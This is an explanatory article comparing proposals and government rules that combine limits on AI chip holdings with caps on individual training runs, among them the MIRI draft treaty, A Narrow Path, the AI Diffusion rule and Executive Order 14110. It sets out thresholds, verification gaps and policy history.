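# Combining limits on AI hardware holdings with limits on individual training runs

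## What are a hardware ceiling and a training-run cap?

A hardware ceiling and a training-run cap both limit the computing power, or compute, used for artificial intelligence. A hardware ceiling limits how many AI chips someone may own, connect together, or keep where inspectors cannot see them. A training-run cap, or run cap, limits how much calculation a developer may use to train one model. Some proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) are layered designs, meaning that they use both.

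### Training, inference and the units of compute

A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Developers usually start with pre-training, one very long run over text or other data. Post-training follows, in shorter runs that teach the model to follow instructions, to reason, or to do one job well. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but the computation for many answers adds up. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the world's AI computing to inference, and cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90% of its own workload.

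A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or group of chips. The two units are easy to confuse in print. Run caps are set in FLOP, while hardware ceilings are set in FLOP/s or numbers of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

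Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s (989 trillion) at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this 16-bit figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed instead. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total on that basis at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A chip that is unusually fast at 8 bits therefore counts for more in Epoch AI's total than it would under the treaty.

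A cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100% because the chips spend some time waiting for data or for each other.

### The size of a run

The relation between hardware and run size is a multiplication:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

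The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a small language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, or 1.33 billion seconds. Multiplying that by 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23).

Any combination of H100s and time that comes to 370,000 chip-hours provides the same total compute. A thousand H100s would take a little over 15 days, a hundred about five months, and ten a bit more than four years. A hardware ceiling limits the number and speed of the chips, while a run cap limits the total compute used in a training run, regardless of how many chips the developer uses or for how long.

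Run size can also be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. For many large language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The European Commission applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators ask for both estimates, because a large gap between them would be a reason to look closer.

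There is more dispute about which compute to count in the total. The European Commission wants developers to count, as a rule, all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that they later discard. It leaves out failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning, the main kind of post-training, usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew apart from one small robotics model. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that post-training made up about 20% of the compute used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and admitted that they would not have expected this a year before. Leaving out post-training has therefore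 become harder to defend. A difference of a few per cent matters little for a limit set in powers of ten, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Leaving out a parent model can matter much more, since its training may have taken far more compute than that of the model that learns from it.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators care about what a model can do, and compute is a proxy for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that capabilities sometimes come to light only after release. A developer can, however, estimate compute when planning a training run. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets, and that compute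 tracks cost, so a threshold doesn't affect small developers.

These limits would do little to restrain AI capability if it were unrelated to compute. The main evidence that the two are related comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its training compute grows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link on 809 finished language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how much training compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder each contributed to a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for AI systems. For the top-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period.

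Below the frontier, the link between compute and capability is much looser. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Even within one company, the efficient models got about 40 times as much out of each FLOP as the inefficient ones. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one fixed, fairly modest score fell by a factor of 50 in about two years. Compute is therefore a good guide to who is pushing the frontier, but it does not reliably indicate what a model of a given size can do. A cap fixed in FLOP lets through more capable models every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours compute limits as a pragmatic if indirect measure of risk, and proposes that an expert panel revise the limits regularly.

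A more serious objection, from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), is that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Models gain ability after training by reasoning for longer, by producing many answers and choosing among them, or by working inside software that gives them tools and memory. Ansari suggests, without measuring it, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. The data of Mertens and colleagues cannot refute this figure, because they end in March 2025 and exclude the compute that a model uses while answering. Ansari still keeps training thresholds as a first screen.

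Heim and Koessler defend training-compute thresholds as a way to pick out models for a closer look, and they think a threshold generally should not determine on its own what a developer must do. An outright ban on runs above a certain size relies far more on compute as a proxy for risk. Scher and colleagues accept that greater reliance because, in their view, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and a limit that is too high would do much more harm than one that is too low.

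### Three limits that share the name "hardware ceiling"

Suppose a company has 50,000 H100-equivalents in ten separate buildings, 5,000 in each. Whether this is legal depends on the kind of ceiling the law sets.

A ceiling on total holdings of, say, 20,000 chips would immediately put the developer in breach. Such a rule has to define "holding", and ownership is a poor definition because most frontier developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A ceiling on ownership would bind the cloud companies and could miss the developer altogether. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* separately counts compute by user.

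A ceiling on the speed of one cluster or facility, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents, would not restrict the company as long as it did not connect its buildings into one cluster. The difficulty is then defining "cluster". In the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network.

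The last kind limits only how much hardware may stay unmonitored. Scher and colleagues set this limit at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Our company could keep all 50,000 chips and buy more if each building was a declared facility, meaning a data centre reported to the authority and open to its checks. The limit is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on any hardware the authority isn't monitoring. Calling it a cap on compute is imprecise, because it doesn't limit anyone's total compute.

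### Ban, approval, notification

Run caps differ in what happens when a planned run exceeds the cap. A ban forbids the run, while a prior-approval rule requires the developer to ask an official, who can refuse or set conditions. Scher and colleagues use both, banning the largest runs, requiring approval for a middle band and leaving smaller runs unrestricted, though the authority they propose could make exceptions for such things as medical technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and draws a similar line between "strict" thresholds, which prohibit runs, and "regulated" ones, which call for a licence or monitoring.

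A notification rule only requires the developer to inform a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It then has duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to train. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know for certain that a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins, so the notice can arrive after training has started. A notification threshold doesn't by itself limit the size of a run, so the term "run cap" is best kept for bans and approval rules.

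### What each limit misses

Chips are easier to count than training runs because chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip can be in only one place and do one customer's work at a time, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. Large clusters are also conspicuous because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The chips also come from very few factories. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

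An inspector can check a hardware ceiling at least partly from outside a data centre, but checking a training-run cap requires information from inside. A training run uses chips and leaves behind little more than a file. A data centre may train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next, with no outward change. Sastry and colleagues note that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running in it. That requires the owner to monitor and report on workloads, which raises privacy problems, and to tell AI work apart from everything else in the building.

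The hardware ceiling does not limit how long a developer can run its chips. A developer limited to using 1,000 H100s in total could, at 50% utilisation, produce 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in under eight months without breaking any rule. The authority could lower the ceiling until reaching the threshold would take longer than any developer would wait, but most AI computing is inference, so the lower ceiling would also take chips away from people who are only running existing models.

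A run cap does cover a developer who trains slowly, because it counts the run's total compute however long the run takes. But it works only on chips that the authority knows about. A developer with a secret cluster will not apply for approval, and there is no cloud company to report the job. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's figures, estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. Many of these are probably in ordinary businesses that nobody has yet catalogued. Still, if hidden sites stay hidden, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

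In theory, each limit covers a gap that the other leaves. The training-run cap restricts long runs on permitted chips, and the ceiling on unmonitored hardware limits anyone who avoids the authority to a cluster too small to make much progress. Whether this works in practice depends on whether inspectors can find hidden chips and tell what declared chips are doing, and whether a single method of evasion could defeat both limits.

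## Which proposals combine the two limits?

Few published proposals put a number on both limits. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four give compute thresholds and the rest deal mainly with verification. Three of those four set one limit in FLOP and another in FLOP/s or chips: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The "pause button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues also combines limits on hardware and on runs, but doesn't set definite figures. Haydn Belfield's two proposed institutions and the 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* also restrict hardware and training, but fit the pattern less neatly.

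### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Its governance team published the draft in November 2025. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement.

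The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and may do smaller ones freely. A separate rule bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and it treats all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a treaty can't recall them, but it can stop developers from building much stronger models from them. As worded, the limit applies to each run, and the definitions include no method for adding up several runs on the same model.

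The ban would start below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could legally train either again. The draft sets the threshold this low because the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 could be trained legally after one year, which is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

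Training runs need approval above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in roughly a week. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, and because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. They also expect inspectors to use the approved runs to track progress on algorithms. If approved models get better without using more training compute, algorithms are still improving, and the thresholds may have to be lowered.

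Every set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. So would any set of slower chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory. Each government would submit a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would still own their chips, but might have to move them into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

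The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. An unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the size at which training runs are banned, and the authors doubt that inspectors could find much smaller clusters. They expect even clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, though they accept that the limit might have to drop to 8.

One optional clause would go beyond the limit on unmonitored chips by letting the agreement's Executive Council limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly. The clause addresses the risk of "breakout", in which a country builds up a huge stock of chips within the rules, then leaves the agreement and trains a dangerous system before anyone can intervene. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic option of dismantling existing chips and the industry that makes them,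 after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against it because they think monitoring can work and they want people to be able to keep using existing AI. They concede that they may not have struck the best balance.

The same people control both limits. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, acts only by consensus. A technical body does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds or the size of a covered cluster at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either government can therefore block a lasting change. This veto matters more for tightening the limits than for loosening them, because algorithms keep improving. In the middle band, inspectors from both countries must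 approve each run in writing before it starts.

Another version of the text, *Article IV*, appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, the book that made MIRI's case to a wide public. It lets an international body called the ISIA exempt activities from the limits if two-thirds of its council agree, so no single government could block an exemption on a council with several members. The ISIA also keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the November draft passes that information to the US and Chinese governments.

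When Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still judged it technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but said that advances in AI could make it less effective. One weakness is an assumption, made in August 2025, that running the models of that time would do little to speed up AI research. According to the November draft, once a model can automate much of AI development, or do catastrophic harm merely by running, limits on training are no longer enough and governments have to control inference too.

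### *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote *A Narrow Path* (2025) with several colleagues. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Like MIRI, both proposals call for preventing superintelligence until people can control it, but they would restrict developers much less.

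In Koopmanschap and Barten's table, both proposals require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27. Both also set a licensing threshold and a cap for processing speed. *A Narrow Path* sets these at 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. Aguirre sets them ten times higher, at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

These two proposals set the threshold for banning training runs a thousand times higher than MIRI's because they disagree with MIRI about how much compute makes a run dangerous. Training gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under the MIRI draft but wouldn't need a training licence under either of these proposals. *A Narrow Path* would probably still require a licence for the hardware, since training the model on 100 H100s at 50% utilisation would take more than three years. If algorithms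 kept improving threefold a year, it would take a little over six years for a 10^24 FLOP run to match what a 10^27 FLOP run can achieve today.

The hardware limits differ in kind as well as size. Unlike MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips, a ban on processing speed still applies after the owner registers the chips or gets a licence. The severity of such a ban depends on which chips count toward the limit, but the table gives only processing speeds. If 10^19 FLOP/s is the limit for one building, a company could get around it by putting up a second building. If it covers everything a company owns, many cloud providers are already over it. The limit could also apply to the chips that run a single AI system, in which case it would restrict inference more than training. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 FLOP/s as a figure proposals use for cluster capacity, but they don't attribute it to Aguirre.

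The two proposals also differ in some of their tools. Both include a register of chip locations, advance approval of training runs and a kill switch for the hardware. *A Narrow Path* adds inspectors and searches for hidden sites using satellites, aircraft and electricity records. Aguirre's plan has none of the search methods that Koopmanschap and Barten catalogue. It relies more on tracking chips from the factory, restricting the links between them, and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Tracking from the factory works for new chips, but tracking chips that people bought before the agreement would depend heavily on owners declaring them.

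*A Narrow Path* also differs from the MIRI draft in requiring developers to get a licence for any change that makes an existing model more capable, however little compute it uses. This would cover effective improvements that fall below MIRI's 10^23 FLOP limit. However, someone has to judge whether a change has made the model more capable, which is harder than measuring compute.

### The "pause button"

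Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the mechanisms that governments would need to halt training above some threshold. They are mostly independent researchers who worked together through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, and one is from the campaign group PauseAI.

The threshold is less clear. Koopmanschap and Barten list the original paper as banning runs above 10^25 FLOP, and Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. But the original mentions 10^25 FLOP, along with 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters, only as examples from regulatory proposals in which exceeding the threshold triggers "higher scrutiny" rather than a ban. It seems safer to read the original as a design that doesn't specify a threshold.

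To limit hardware, the design would have governments set yearly production quotas for AI chips, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Export authorities could also limit how many chips each buyer may purchase. Inside data centres, grouping chips into fixed sets would restrict how many can work together at high speed. To limit training runs, chips would count their own operations and either stop at a set total or need a new licence once they had used up their allowance.

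The paper makes one of the clearer arguments for using both kinds of limit: each is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. A developer could defeat a cap on each chip's total operations by dividing a big run into pieces that each stay below it, so the paper suggests adding limits on cluster size. It also expects fixed sets to become less effective as developers get better at training over slow connections, and recommends them only together with something that tracks total compute over time. But dividing up a run also works against fixed sets, as the paper acknowledges. Having both limits doesn't solve the problem unless somebody can link the pieces and add them up.

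This proposal spreads responsibility more widely than the MIRI draft does. An international or multilateral body defines the FLOP limits and certifies the hardware. National authorities divide up the production quotas under an international agreement or an alliance of chip-producing countries, while a council under the G7, OECD or UN handles export rules. The proposal doesn't explain how these bodies would keep their numbers consistent. If the council allowed more chip exports, the body in charge of FLOP limits would have more hardware to police and no say in that decision.

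### Belfield's two institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that each country require by law risk assessments and approval before frontier training runs, reports on how data centres use their chips, and checks before release. An International AI Agency, which Belfield models on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor and certify these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar any state without a certified system from importing advanced chips.

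Under Belfield's proposal, certified countries can import chips without limit, and uncertified countries can import none. The chip agreement therefore gives governments a reason to adopt the rules on training runs, rather than covering a gap in those rules. The MIRI draft similarly sets a presumption of denial for sales to countries outside the agreement and describes access to chips as a benefit of joining. Both threats depend on the suppliers' control of the market, because a country that can make its own advanced chips has less to fear from an import ban. Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging domestic supply chain.

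Belfield also leaves more to national governments, which approve the runs while the international agency judges whether their regulation is good enough. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector from a rival power can stop an individual run. Governments would give up less under Belfield's version, so it may be easier to agree on, but a sympathetic regulator could approve a run that a foreign inspector would have stopped.

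### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. It describes, year by year, what the group thinks governments should do to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

The plan limits hardware, but it limits the capability of trained models rather than the FLOP used to train them. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans while AI systems work on the safety problem. Alexander's summary mentions no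 cap on the FLOP of a single run. According to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of a podcast episode about the plan, nations also use a cap-and-trade scheme for compute to keep growth to one doubling a year, which is something like a ceiling on total compute.

A capability ceiling doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, but developers can't tell in advance whether a run will exceed it, which is why Scher and colleagues chose FLOP instead. In Plan A, auditors would have to monitor models during training and stop a run before it exceeds the ceiling, which is much harder than checking a planned run against a FLOP limit.

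Plan A also tolerates more hidden hardware than Scher and colleagues' proposal does. It expects to find 98.5% of existing chips. On Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, and the stock will be larger by the time such a deal could start. Plan A estimates that a country would need more than ten years to build a dangerous AI with its hidden share. It aims to be finished before then, which is one reason it opposes a pause lasting decades. Scher and colleagues want a halt with no fixed end, which leaves less room for hidden chips.

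One person who spent months on Plan A would put more weight on hardware. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, they argue for building far fewer data centres. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly for lack of chips, and the commenter thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would limit the world's total hardware and would not need a cap on individual training runs.

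AI Futures Project's later paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests a different kind of rule for the United States alone. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The rule limits neither a company's holdings nor the size of any one run, and the compute available for improving capabilities grows as the company buys more chips. For a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation, 5% would be about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a year, or eighty times the largest run that the MIRI draft allows.

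### The designs side by side

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* below are those that Koopmanschap and Barten report. "H100e" stands for H100-equivalents.

| Design | Hardware limit | What that limit covers | Limit on training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 16 H100e outside declared facilities; optional limit on yearly chip production | Unmonitored chips; also world output if the Council uses the option | Approval above 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24; ban on post-training above 10^23 | US and China by consensus, with a technical body under them |
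| *A Narrow Path* | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100e); ban above 10^19 (10,000 H100e) | Processing speed, even if declared | Licence above 10^25 FLOP; ban above 10^27; licence for changes that raise capability | A licensing authority |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100e); ban above 10^20 (100,000 H100e) | Processing speed, even if declared | Licence above 10^25 FLOP; ban above 10^27 | A licensing authority |
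| "Pause button" | Production quotas, purchase quotas, fixed sets | World output; each buyer's purchases; single clusters | FLOP limits built into chips; 10^25 only as an example | Several international and national bodies |
| Belfield's institutions | No advanced chip imports without certified regulation | A whole country's access to imports | Approval before frontier runs | National regulators, with an international agency to certify them |
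| *AI 2040: Plan A* | All chips in jointly audited sites; cap-and-trade for compute | Unmonitored chips; growth in total compute | A moving ceiling on capability | US and China together |

None of the designs clearly sets a fixed maximum on the chips that one company may own. The purchase quotas in the "pause button" paper come closest, but they limit what a buyer can add, not what it already has. Production quotas limit the world's total stock, and they do so slowly. AI chips last only a few years, so if factories made a million a year and each chip lasted four years, the stock would settle at about four million. More than that are in use today, so the stock would take several years to fall to that level.

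These details determine how each proposal would treat the company from the previous section, which has 50,000 H100-equivalents spread evenly over ten buildings. Under the MIRI draft and Plan A, it could keep operating once inspectors had access to all ten sites. Under *A Narrow Path*, each building would need a licence but fall below the ban, because it runs at about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If the ban applied to all ten together, their total of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be five times the limit, though still only half of what Aguirre would allow. The "pause button" rules might have stopped the company from buying so many chips, or might now stop it from linking the buildings. Under Belfield's scheme, the company's next import would depend on whether its government had passed the required laws, not on how many chips the company has.

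## Have governments ever combined them?

No government has yet enforced a hardware ceiling and a run cap together. The United States came closest, with a 2023 executive order that made companies report both large training runs and large clusters, and a January 2025 export rule that rationed chips for most of the world and put conditions on large runs. President Trump's administration dropped both within four months of taking office. Current US export policy restricts hardware but largely leaves training runs alone, while the European Union has a threshold for runs but no limit on hardware.

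### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created two reporting duties under a law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a powerful general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and had to describe its security measures and safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

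The order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. *Keep the Future Human* would ban hardware altogether at that speed, but the order let a company build a cluster of any size and train any model on it, provided it told the government. At 50% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would pass 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. The cluster reports would therefore also have shown where a reportable run could happen quickly. In principle, officials could have asked the owner of a huge cluster why it had no runs to report.

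The order required American companies to report if they crossed either threshold, which covered more cases than one threshold alone would have. It also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report large runs by foreign customers. Until the department chose its own criteria, a run counted as large only if it passed 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the speed threshold. Requiring both covered fewer runs than either threshold alone would have. For example, a foreign customer who passed 10^26 operations by training more slowly on a cluster below the speed threshold would have fallen outside the definition.

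The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs the Commerce Department's export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. It sent AI developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have added quarterly reports on any runs and clusters planned for the next six months, which is much earlier notice than the EU gets. The rule would also have dropped the condition that a cluster be in one data centre, so it would have covered companies that linked several buildings. However, it would have raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits per second.

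BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that nearly every model then in use was below the threshold for training runs. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sees the order as proof that governments can administer reporting on compute, but adds that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a company had reason to cheat. Calling it proof seems a little generous, because surveying a few rich companies whose models were nearly all below the threshold is about the easiest case there could be.

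Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI sets no threshold for either hardware holdings or individual training runs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and a classified test of a model's hacking ability determines which models qualify.

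### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced American chips almost freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none, and all other countries could buy them up to a set limit.

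The rule measured the allowance in "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The measure therefore avoids an ambiguity in the executive order, which didn't specify a precision. The allowance was 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Once a country reached it, BIS would refuse further licences. Chips that arrived before 2025 didn't count, so the rule capped additions to a country's holdings rather than the total.

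Buyers also had several ways around the allowance, all of them legal. The regulation that BIS (2025) issued set these terms for countries in the middle group, with chip numbers converted here into H100-equivalents:

| Route | Chips allowed | Condition on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 a year for each buyer, outside the country's allowance | No general condition |
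| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 for the whole country through 2027, or up to double that if its government gave the US assurances | No general condition |
| Approved company, one country at a time | About 40,000 for each company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, outside the country's allowance | Needs BIS's permission |
| Approved American or allied company, worldwide | At most 7% of the company's chips in any one of these countries and 25% in all of them together | Needs BIS's permission |

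If the company with 50,000 H100-equivalents were Brazilian and had bought them all under ordinary licences, it would have used up Brazil's entire allowance. If it gained approved status, its chips would no longer count against that allowance, and it could grow to more than six times its current size by 2027. In return, it would have to meet strict security standards, report the chips in each facility twice a year, open its records to inspection and ask permission before training a very large model in Brazil.

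The Diffusion rule therefore mostly applied one limit or the other, rather than both. Buyers under ordinary licences faced a hard limit on chips but no general limit on training, although a run on 50,000 H100s could exceed 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Approved companies could have far more chips but needed permission for large training runs. This resembles Belfield's proposal, except that the rule offered chips as a reward to companies as well as governments.

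The training condition covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights, or parameters, private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS also required a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad, and would normally refuse one if the recipient was from outside the United States and its eighteen allies. Without this control, a company could have trained a model in the United States and sent the weights abroad. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

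An approved company could fine-tune a controlled model in the middle group of countries without permission, as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 25% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that limit is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 250 times what the MIRI draft allows for post-training.

The threshold would also have risen with each stronger open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the controls exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Restricting a closed model achieves little when an equally good one is free, but the exemption also meant that a Chinese company could have loosened an American rule by publishing a good enough model. Thresholds in the MIRI draft are expected to fall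 over time because the draft aims to hold capability still. BIS was trying to preserve a lead, so its threshold would have risen as competitors improved.

The Diffusion rule is the closest any government has come to combining the two kinds of limits in law, but it mostly governed where frontier training could happen and who could do it. American companies, including the leading developers, could therefore still own any number of chips in the United States and train models of any size there.

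### The withdrawal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters didn't have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by making them second-tier. The rule's middle group of countries included India and 19 of NATO's 32 members.

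Most of the opposition seems to have been to the rule's limits on hardware. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Oracle, which rents them out, lobbied hardest, according to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025). Some opponents argued that rationing would push customers towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Biden officials replied that China couldn't yet export AI chips in large numbers. The threshold for models had less immediate effect, since no existing model met it. Winter-Levy thought much of the rule's basis was sound but called the rule highly complex and full of carve-outs, so lobbyists weren't the only ones who found it burdensome.

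The rule also had defenders. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, called it rigid in a policy brief but thought it would probably have done a lot to keep leading AI technology from China. Neither side could cite results, because the rule ended two days before anyone had to obey it.

BIS promised a replacement and meanwhile issued guidance. In one document, it warned that exporters may need a licence if they know a cloud company will use their chips to train models for Chinese firms. That test depends on the customer and the purpose, and includes no chip allowance. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that, once the rescission was official, no US export control would restrict renting out computing power itself.

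### Current export rules and the superintelligence bill

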